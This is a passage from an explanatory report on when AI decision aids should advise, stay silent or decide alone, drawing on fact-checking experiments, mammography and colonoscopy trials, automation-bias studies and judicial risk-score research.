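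Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how a better AI would change the best policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly with web access, and some of its apparent errors came from faulty labels. Using the curve from 2024, they estimate that people would still decide 13.9% of the statements under the best policy, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But people would add only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, compared with 2.3 before. If people had to decide every statement while seeing the AI's scores, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than that of the AI alone.

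This calculation assumes that people do as well on statements the new model cannot settle as on those the old model could not. But a person with a search engine may also fail to settle a statement that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot settle with a web search, so even 0.4 points could be too high.

### Why silence looked better elsewhere

Several rules in earlier sections withhold advice in borderline cases so that people will decide better. In the fact-checking experiment, the stoplight in effect withheld the middle scores by showing everything between 40% and 68% as 57%, and accuracy hardly changed.

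One reason for the difference is that McLaughlin and Spiess assume a person must make the final decision. Under that assumption, if people resist good advice, the designer can only change what they see. When the decision can also be automated, withholding a recommendation is best only if the person deciding unaided would do better than both the AI alone and the person with the recommendation. This is seldom the case when the AI's predictions are confident.

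The participants also risked no blame for disagreeing with the AI. In the earlier example of hidden risk scores, a judge who never releases against an implied recommendation is right 62.5% of the time when the score is just below 50% and 50% of the time when it is just above. A curve with such a drop is not convex, so the V method would also recommend hiding scores around 50%. The two approaches therefore give the same advice for a given decision-maker, but they were applied to people who behave differently.

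Whether hiding scores helps also depends on how much seeing them reduces people's effort. Agarwal and colleagues note that scores reduced effort far less in their experiment than a more precise AI did in Dell'Acqua's. If people stop working as soon as the AI looks fairly sure, hiding some scores can help.

Whether to automate also depends on whether people know something the AI doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their results with those of Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), who studied a task in which the AI had all the information that people had. A binary recommendation worked better there than exact probabilities, but automation would have done better still because people had no information to add.

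### When the person and the AI share evidence

Amin and colleagues object that when the person and the AI have overlapping evidence, the person's accuracy typically depends on more than the displayed probability. Agarwal and colleagues themselves give an extreme example, in which both always have exactly the same evidence. When the AI gives 50%, the person is guessing too and is right half the time. Now suppose the AI is certain about each of a group of statements, half of them true and half false, and the system hides its scores. The method predicts that people will again be right half the time, because half the statements are true. But they have the same conclusive evidence as the AI, so they will get every statement right.

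The method can therefore underestimate how well people do when they don't see the AI's score. In the experiment, people without scores were right 68.9% of the time, slightly more than the predicted 67.3%, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people. The AI's estimates correlated only modestly with those of unaided people, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The correlation is probably much higher between a radiologist and an AI that examine the same scan.

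Agarwal and colleagues reply that showing the scores can still be best under the weaker assumption that hiding a mixture of them never raises accuracy. But in Amin and colleagues' overlap model, hiding sometimes does raise accuracy, because people who see the AI's estimate count the shared evidence twice. A hospital cannot test this assumption using only records of people who always saw the scores. It would have to withhold the scores in some cases and compare the results, as the second stage of the fact-checking experiment did.

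### Learning to defer

Computer scientists had already studied selective automation under the name "learning to defer." Madras and colleagues (2018) trained models that could pass a case to a person, taking into account how that person was likely to decide. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a way to train the model and its rule for passing on cases together, so that the model can concentrate on the cases it will keep. CoDoC, a later system from Google DeepMind, learns when to rely on an existing diagnostic AI and when to defer to a clinician.

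Amin and colleagues point out that these methods take the person's way of deciding as given and hand over the case without the AI's information. The methods are therefore unreliable for predicting what people will do with advice. In the fact-checking experiment, predictions based on the accuracy of unaided people would have been 61% for the stoplight's low group and 74% for its high group. V predicted 73% and 79%, and the actual figures were 73% and 78%.

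Recent work drops other simplifications. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers experts whose performance changes over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts with too many cases. If every deferred scan joins a queue, sending a radiologist one more scan delays every scan behind it, so the AI should keep some scans that the radiologist would read slightly better than it would.

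### Dividing the work in breast screening

The largest trial of this kind, in Sweden, used AI to allocate radiologists' time and left the decisions to them. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. In the trial, an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

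The radiologists saw every score. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks. They had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. Among about the first 80,000 women, the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the comparison group's 83,231.

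*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

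| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). This ruled out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit but did not establish a reduction. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity therefore overstates the benefit to patients.

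The trial cannot separate the effect of allocating readings from the effect of the scores and marks. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Removing the second reader should therefore have lowered detection slightly, so the AI's help to radiologists probably more than made up for the loss. If so, assistance mattered here, unlike in the fact-checking experiment. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every examination.

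A Spanish trial went further and let the AI clear women by itself. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compares two ways of reading the same examinations from 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, examinations with scores of 1 to 7, about 70% of the total, counted as normal without a radiologist seeing them, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. The strategy cut radiologists' workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it raised the recall rate by 15%, from 4.8% to 5.5%, and so failed the trial's requirement that recalls not be appreciably worse.

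OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and missed 24 that standard reading found. Eleven of those 24 were in examinations that the AI had cleared, or about one in every 2,000 examinations it cleared. The strategy found 30 more cancers in total but led to roughly 220 more recalls, which is about six needless recalls for each additional cancer. Leaving aside the saved labour, the strategy is better than standard reading if missing a cancer is more than about six times as bad as a needless recall.

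Automation cannot have caused the additional recalls, because nobody recalls a woman whose examination the AI has cleared. The additional recalls and the additional cancers detected must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support. A clinic could automate the low-risk examinations and give radiologists no AI support on the others, but the trial did not test that combination.

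Other studies have had better results on recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, finds that triage left cancer detection about the same and reduced recalls by 11%. The studies used cut-offs chosen to keep detection at its previous level, which partly explains why it changed little.

Laws and guidelines may limit how much clinics can automate. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, treats replacing one of two radiologists with AI as the most that European guidelines and the EU's AI Act currently allow. It adds that halving the number of readings has only a low to moderate effect on a breast radiologist's total workload, because each reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds and readings are a small part of the job.

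### Authority and effort

People may also work harder when they are in charge. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that gives the final decision to either an employee or an AI. Both look for a good project. Whichever has authority chooses its preferred project if it has found it, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion. If neither finds a project, the organisation gets nothing.

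When the AI has authority, the employee's work matters only if the AI fails, so a better AI gives the employee less reason to try. An employee with authority always benefits from finding their preferred project, though they can still fall back on the AI's suggestion.

Suppose the AI's choice is worth 1 to the organisation and the employee's is worth 0.9, because their aims differ slightly. The employee values the AI's choice half as much as their own, and would find a project 60% of the time with no AI. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the model gives these results:

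| How often the AI finds a project | Employee's success rate: AI in charge | Employee's success rate: employee in charge | Value to organisation: AI in charge | Value to organisation: employee in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 45% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 12% | 36% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 3% | 32% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

When the AI finds a project 50% of the time, the organisation should put the employee in charge, even though the AI makes slightly better choices. If the employee's success rate stayed at 45% when the AI was in charge, the organisation would get 0.70 and should prefer the AI. Giving the employee authority is better only because the employee then makes more effort. When the AI finds a project 95% of the time, that extra effort no longer makes up for the difference in aims.

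A better AI can leave the organisation worse off. Suppose the employee is so motivated that, without an AI, they would always find a project, and that this is worth 0.9 to the organisation. An AI with authority would then have to succeed more than about 89% of the time to improve on that result. Athey and colleagues also describe conditions under which an organisation would choose a biased AI, because employees who dislike its choices work harder to avoid them.

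These results come from a model, without data on how strongly people's effort responds. Selective automation should weaken the effect, since people receive the cases the AI is least able to handle for them. In the fact-checking experiment, participants who saw every AI score spent 8% less time than those who saw none, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this hardly changed the quality of participants' own evidence. The loss was clearest for statements the AI rated as probably false, where that evidence pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often. Participants made the final decision in both groups, so the comparison measures the effect of seeing the AI's score, not of losing authority to the AI.

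## What people infer from silence and how they adapt

When a system withholds advice, the person still has to decide. Designers often predict that decision from records made before the system existed, which assumes that having the system doesn't change how people decide without advice. McLaughlin and Spiess assume only that people's own decisions do not get worse on average once they have the system, but even that can be wrong. People may misread the lack of advice, look less carefully because they expect a warning, or lose skills they no longer practise.

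### What silence implies about a case

McLaughlin and Spiess treat an unassisted decision as one made with a system that is always silent. Silence then reveals nothing, because it is the same for every case. Once the system gives advice on some cases only, a person who knows the rule can work out the average risk in the rest:

risk after silence = bad outcomes among cases without advice / number of cases without advice

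Suppose a model divides 100 defendants into five groups of 20, with risks of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. One court hides the middle scores of 10%, 20% and 30%, and another hides the low scores of 5% and 10%. At the hearing, the judge may notice a worrying sign, which doubles the odds that the defendant will offend or abscond, or a reassuring one, which halves them. Among defendants who would behave the same way, these signs are unrelated to the model's score.

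| | No system | Middling scores hidden | Low scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants without a score | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, would offend or abscond | 25 | 12 | 3 |
| Risk before the hearing | 25% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Risk after a reassuring sign | 14% | 11% | 4% |
| Risk after a worrying sign | 40% | 33% | 14% |

With the running case's threshold of 20%, a judge without the system should detain the defendant after a worrying sign and release them after a reassuring one. The judge should do the same when the court hides middling scores, so records of unassisted decisions are a fair guide to the judge's active decisions. When the court hides low scores, silence works like a recommendation to release, because the judge should release the defendant after either sign.

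A judge who doesn't know the rule can misread silence in two ways. If the court hides low scores and the judge treats silence as uninformative, the judge detains defendants with a 14% risk, at an average loss of 0.86 instead of 0.56. If the court hides middling scores and the judge takes silence to mean low risk, the judge releases defendants with a 33% risk, at an average loss of 1.33 instead of 0.67. The second mistake increases the average loss by more than twice as much as the first.

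Silence can also mean the system has failed. Suppose the court hides low scores, but a fault also blanks one score in ten, regardless of risk. The average risk when no score appears rises from 7.5% to 11%. If there is also a worrying sign, the risk rises from 14% to just over 20%, which is enough to change the right decision.

Users cannot always tell whether an AI assistant's silence is deliberate. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes a test of SpotMe, an assistant that decides when to step in and when to stay silent. Some of the 16 participants initially took its silence for a delay, or thought it was waiting for a question. They recognised the silence as a decision only after they saw a log of the times SpotMe had chosen not to act.

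When people answer before the system responds, they may take silence as approval of their answer. That is reasonable if the system gives advice whenever its recommendation differs from theirs. But TeamRules also withholds advice when it predicts that the person will reject it, so a doctor could become more confident in a diagnosis that differs from the model's.

### Missing what the machine does not flag

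An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because an automated aid failed to flag it. In the classic experiment on these errors, people without an aid outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect one, according to the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

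Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong advice on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

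| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not flag | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while those without it missed 3%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called the gap a cause for alarm about modern cockpits. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them respond to the many events it handled correctly.

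Distrust alone would not have prevented the omissions. On average, students thought the aid flagged 81% of events, when it actually flagged 94%, yet they still failed to check the gauges.

The aid raised correct responses by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly, and raised misses by 38 points on events it did not flag. If those effects held and the aid never gave wrong advice, it would do more harm than good once it failed to flag about a quarter of events. This is a rough guide, since students would probably watch the gauges more closely if the aid missed that many. The two effects were also scored slightly differently, because any response to an unflagged event, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it.

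A system's silence is most dangerous when people must notice a problem before they can decide what to do about it. A doctor searching the bowel for polyps (growths that can become cancerous) may never see one that the machine missed. A judge cannot overlook a defendant in court, but may ask fewer questions when the system shows no warning.

AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspected polyps on the live video, so they are silent about the areas they leave unmarked. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes travelled significantly less when the AI was on. Doctors who search less could miss more unmarked polyps, but a change in gaze does not prove that they do.

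People can be at least as careful with a machine as with a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave a second opinion on mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. The AI still lowered overall accuracy from 85.0% to 80.8%, because it raised more false alarms. It also gave the radiologist an explicit opinion to check, which a silent system would not.

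### When there are too many alerts

A designer could reduce omission errors by flagging more cases, but people may then stop paying attention to the flags. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on clinical decision support in which high volumes of recommendations substantially reduced the share that clinicians accepted. They also describe a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments ignored AI tools' opinions entirely because reconciling those opinions with their own was too burdensome.

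An additional alert can therefore do harm even if its advice is right. Suppose a hospital system gives doctors ten important alerts a day, and each prevents a loss of 4 if followed. Doctors follow 60% of them, which prevents a loss of 24 a day. The hospital then adds 40 minor alerts a day that each prevent a loss of 0.5 if followed. Following all 50 alerts would prevent a loss of 60. But if the added alerts cause doctors to follow less than 40% of each kind, the system prevents a loss of less than 24, which is worse than with the ten important alerts alone.

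False alarms and the form of an alert can also affect how doctors respond to AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that some doctors found their AI's sound signal especially disturbing. They did not object to the box it drew around suspected polyps, though false markings could be exhausting.

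A machine's recommendations can also create work when someone has to settle disagreements. In the ScreenTrustCAD screening trial, replacing the second of two radiologists with an AI halved the number of readings by radiologists, but 38% more cases needed arbitration. In another evaluation, arbitration rose by 11% unless the researchers tuned the AI's cut-off in advance. A hospital can therefore limit the extra work by considering staff workload as well as the model's accuracy when it chooses the cut-off.

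Withholding the least valuable advice is one remedy, but it may not suit everyone. In the finance experiment, gaps in the advice increased willingness to accept it only among people who rated themselves experts.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

People who rely on advice for long enough may make worse decisions without it. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. According to Zhou's review, the share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

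After AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it, so doctors could infer nothing about a patient from its absence. If the fall is real and the patients were comparable, the doctors themselves must have changed.

Zhou doubts that the patients were comparable, since the study does not make clear whether all the later ones came from the random assignment. The study also does not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for polyps. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but this should have raised detection, so it cannot explain the fall. The consequences for patients are uncertain, because doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination in both periods.

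Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians, and it lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends as other possible explanations for their result. Even a real decline might reflect less effort instead of lost skill. To distinguish between them, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing a tool to teams in random order, tracking how much they practise, and testing them without the tool.

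If the effect is real, trials of the AI may also have overstated its benefit. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If using AI elsewhere had lowered the unassisted rate by six points, the true benefit would be two points instead of eight. Nobody can tell how much this matters without knowing which doctors in the comparison groups had already used AI.

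Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

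Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the less experienced doctors, the apparent gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor performed each examination, since the three with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last period. But the results do not rule out a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had also been in the study for 17 months longer, on average, by the last period, so ordinary learning could have hidden a decline.

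Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. This would be reassuring for a hospital that removes its AI, but not for one that withholds advice selectively, because each doctor there would keep switching between cases with and without help, as the Polish doctors did.

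### Whether intermittent advice preserves skill

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. AI improved participants' answers while they had it. When it was taken away after 10 to 15 minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it.

The timing of help seems to matter. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports a three-month study of chess clubs in which students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30%, while those who got help only at times set by the system improved by 64%. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, the students with on-demand help knew they relied on it too much but used it more and more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human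 Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when it was cheaper. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, but this may be because weaker solvers were more likely to ask.

Restricting AI help may only keep people from losing skill, not make them more skilled. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants which guide people without giving them the answer can protect their later performance, but have not yet made them perform better than people who never had AI.

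More extensive AI assistance can also teach people more. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants assessed 15 cases for cancer with or without AI, then assessed further cases without it. For one group, the AI only highlighted suspicious nodules and estimated the probability of cancer. For another, it also pointed out diagnostic features, so participants could learn what to look for. Accuracy in the later cases was 87.7% after this full assistance, 82.4% after the partial version and 77.8% after no assistance.

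Expertise may determine who benefits. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a three-month experiment in which AI improved patent lawyers' drafting. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than a comparison group. Among software developers learning a new programming library, AI lowered average scores on a later quiz.

These experiments mostly concern people who are learning, and none tests whether withholding advice maintains the skills of experienced judges or doctors. A rule that withholds advice where people already decide well would also make them practise on the wrong cases. For example, if a hospital's system always advises on difficult scans, its radiologists will read only the easy ones unaided.

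Practice without AI should therefore include cases on which the system would normally advise. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. They also recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. The main drawback of turning the AI off is that some real patients would go without useful advice, which simulation avoids.

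### When an update changes the machine

Practice also teaches people when to trust a particular model, though an update to the model can make that understanding obsolete. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues, on people's mental models of AI, which concluded that understanding the algorithm is vital for complementarity.

Suppose a doctor has learned that a model is reliable on common conditions, which make up 80% of cases, but not on rare ones. The doctor follows the model on the common conditions and diagnoses the rare ones independently, with 80% accuracy. The developer then releases a better model.

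| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on common conditions | 90% | 88% |
| Model's accuracy on rare conditions | 50% | 95% |
| Model alone, all cases | 82% | 89.4% |
| Doctor with the old habits, all cases | 88% | 86.4% |

The model improves by more than seven points, but the doctor performs worse until they learn to follow the model on rare conditions. The hospital could warn the doctor, or the developer could avoid adding errors where users have learned to trust the model.

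An update can also change what silence means. Suppose the court that hides scores of 5% and 10% begins to hide scores of 20% too, and nothing on the screen shows the change. When no score appears and there is a worrying sign, a judge who has learned the old rule will estimate a risk of 14% and release the defendant. But the risk is now 21%, so the judge should detain the defendant.

### What to tell users about the rule

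Users need to know which cases go without advice and how those cases usually turn out. In the court that hides middling scores, the screen could show that the model's estimate was between 10% and 30%, and that one in five such defendants offends or absconds. If a score is missing because of a fault, the screen should show a different message. The court should also announce any update that changes the range or the one-in-five rate.

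A vague explanation of when an AI gives advice does not let people work out why it is silent. Wolczynski and colleagues' participants knew only that the AI gave advice when it judged that its advice would help, and they saw "No advice available" when it gave none. A judge given that explanation could not tell whether silence meant a low risk, an uncertain prediction or a technical problem. Even this simple policy was hard to explain. The researchers tested successive versions of the instructions on 360 people before the experiment, and then excluded participants who still misunderstood whether the AI would always give advice.

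A log of past decisions can help people understand a system's silence. When asked whether seeing when SpotMe had stayed silent helped them understand its decisions, all 16 users gave a rating of 5 or higher, most often 7. Fifteen also found the information easy to understand. But users still wanted to know how SpotMe got from what it observed to its decision to act or stay silent, which a list of the data it used would not explain.

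Simple rules are probably easier to use, though the evidence is limited. In the hiring experiment, where many participants misunderstood their algorithm, the theoretically best rule did no better than a simpler one that never withheld advice. No one has varied the complexity of a withholding rule while keeping its potential benefit the same.

Some rules, such as Noti and Chen's, are too complicated to state in full. A designer can still report how often people are right when the system gives no advice, and how often the hidden prediction differs from their decisions. Before relying on the rule, a court or hospital should ask users what they think a missing recommendation means and compare their answers with its records.

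## Error costs, fairness and responsibility in courts and hospitals

Most of the evidence on withholding advice comes from models and online experiments. In courts and hospitals, errors harm real defendants and patients, and the people involved disagree about which errors are worse. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on courts and concludes that risk scores and similar tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. None of the field studies below tested a selective rule in practice, but some show what people do when a system makes no recommendation.

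### Virginia's one-sided recommendations

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it also aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) study the risk score the state introduced for this purpose in July 2002. The score used facts such as age, employment and criminal record to predict whether an offender would be convicted of another felony within three years. Officials ticked a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet for roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of offenders. They left the box empty for everyone else, though the judge could find the score on a later page.

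Besides informing judges, the tick let them give probation or a shorter jail term without a written explanation. Virginia's judges must explain any sentence outside the state's guidelines, and the tick made these lighter sentences count as following them. Offenders who scored just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders with a tick.

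Overall, incarceration did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change, and found that judges became more lenient with low-scoring offenders and harsher with high-scoring ones. Judges therefore seem to have read an empty box as advice to be harsh, although some may have looked up the score itself.

With Virginia's separate score for sex offenders, by contrast, officials ticked a box only for higher-risk offenders, and the tick raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%. Offenders just above a cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below it. But incarceration and sentence lengths fell overall, even though the policy was meant to allow longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the score protected judges politically, because if an offender without a tick committed another crime, the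 judge could point out that the state's own tool had not rated that person as high-risk.

Judges may treat the absence of a tick as the opposite of a tick. This would fit both results, but it is only a hypothesis. If a designer wants the absence of a recommendation to be neutral, the system should probably make recommendations in both directions and none for cases in between, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's example with a neutral option.

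The nonviolent score did not clearly reduce reoffending, and judges seemed to use it less over time. Crime is hard to predict, and even a new model that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. The judges also had aims that the score ignored, which matters for the choice of error costs below.

### Overrides in two pretrial courts

Bail decisions allow a more direct check on whether judges improve on an algorithm's advice when they overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw the algorithm's recommendation in every case, and it influenced their decisions. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

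A judge may overrule the algorithm because they see risks it misses, or only because they want to release more people. To distinguish these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they compared that judge with a rule that would release the 83% with the lowest risk scores.

The selective labels problem arises here too, because the judge will have detained some of the people the rule would release. But cases reach these judges more or less at random, so all the judges see similar defendants. Among defendants below a given score, the researchers measured how the misconduct rate of those released varied with the judge's release rate. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released everyone below that score.

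On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. If 830 of 1,000 defendants are released, about 20 more of them commit misconduct than under the rule. The judge and the rule release the same number of people, so the judge must also detain about 20 more people who would not have committed misconduct. The overrides therefore add about 20 errors of each kind, and the rule does better however the court weighs the two. With the running case's weights of 1 and 4, the added loss is 20 × (1 + 4) = 100.

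About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. In a survey, the judges who beat the algorithm put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while those who did worse put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The judges who did worse were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

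A court might therefore want to let the best judges overrule the algorithm and discourage the others, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones. Judges in the study also always had the recommendation, so the study cannot show whether hiding it would help. If the weaker judges' private information is mostly noise, hiding the recommendation would probably make their decisions worse.

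These judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Much of their private information was therefore in writing, and a better algorithm could have used it.

The Dane County trial hid the algorithm's recommendation from judges in a random half of cases. The table uses Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts to show how often judges in each court departed from the recommendation, whether or not they had seen it.

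| | Dane County, advice hidden | Dane County, advice shown | Mid-Atlantic city, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient than a harsh recommendation | 57% | 48% | 54% |
| Harsher than a lenient recommendation | 15% | 11% | 12% |

Dane County's figures are for cash bail and the city's are for actual detention, but in both places judges rejected about half of the harsh recommendations and few of the lenient ones. In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the advice. As in Virginia, the advice changed who received the harsher decision more than how many people did.

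Dane County's formula made more needlessly harsh decisions than the judge, while the mid-Atlantic algorithm beat most judges. Both results could be true of the same tool, because an algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend detention too often. The Dane County analysis tested the formula at its own cut-off, which recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas the mid-Atlantic study let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did.

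The Dane County result also depends on how heavily each error is weighted. When the bad outcome is a new crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues find clear evidence that the judge beats the formula, but only when they count a needless cash bail as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. The running case counts needless bail as a quarter as bad, and at that ratio the data do not show whether the judge or the formula is better. The formula had no clear advantage at any ratio from 1:100 to 100:1. These figures cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

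### How error costs determine which cases get no advice

Suppose a court wants its system to recommend an action only when nothing the judge might notice at the hearing would change the right decision. As in the previous section's example, a worrying sign doubles the odds that the defendant will offend or abscond, and a reassuring one halves them. The table shows the system's message at six levels of risk as a bad release becomes more serious relative to a needless detention.

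| c_II / c_I | Decision threshold | 3% risk | 8% | 15% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | release | release | release | release | silence | silence |
| 2 | 33% | release | release | release | silence | silence | detain |
| 4 | 20% | release | release | silence | silence | detain | detain |
| 10 | 9% | release | silence | silence | detain | detain | detain |

Changing the ratio can change the system's recommendation even when the defendant and the model's prediction stay the same. For example, a defendant might have a 25% risk, which a worrying sign would raise to 40% and a reassuring one would lower to 14%. At a ratio of 1, both figures are below the threshold, so the system recommends release. At 2 or 4, the threshold lies between them, so the system makes no recommendation and the judge decides. At 10, both are above the threshold, so the system recommends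 detention.

If 100 defendants have a 25% risk, raising the ratio from 4 to 10 moves all of them from no recommendation to a recommendation to detain, although 75 of them would have behaved if released.

The people involved have reasons to weigh the two kinds of error differently. A defendant suffers all the harm of a needless detention, while a future victim suffers much of the harm of a bad release. Virginia's judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has larger consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* suggests that this pressure grows before an election.

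A designer who sets a risk cut-off may not notice that it implies how bad one error is relative to the other. A court that recommends detention above a risk of p behaves as if a bad release were (1 − p) / p times as bad as a needless detention, so a cut-off of 10% implies a ratio of 9. Virginia set its cut-off to select a quarter of offenders, so it did not have to say how many needless prison terms it would accept to prevent one crime.

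When the algorithm gives no recommendation, the judge applies their own ratio instead of the designer's. In the row for a ratio of 4, suppose there are 100 defendants at each level of risk. The 200 who get no recommendation have an average risk of 20%. The court wants the judge to release the 120 with a reassuring sign, whose risk is 11%. But a judge who privately uses a ratio of 10 detains anyone whose risk is above 9%, and so detains all 200. Of the 120 the court wanted released, 107 would have behaved. If the designer thinks judges are too harsh, a recommendation to release may work better than no recommendation, as Albright's study of Kentucky suggests.

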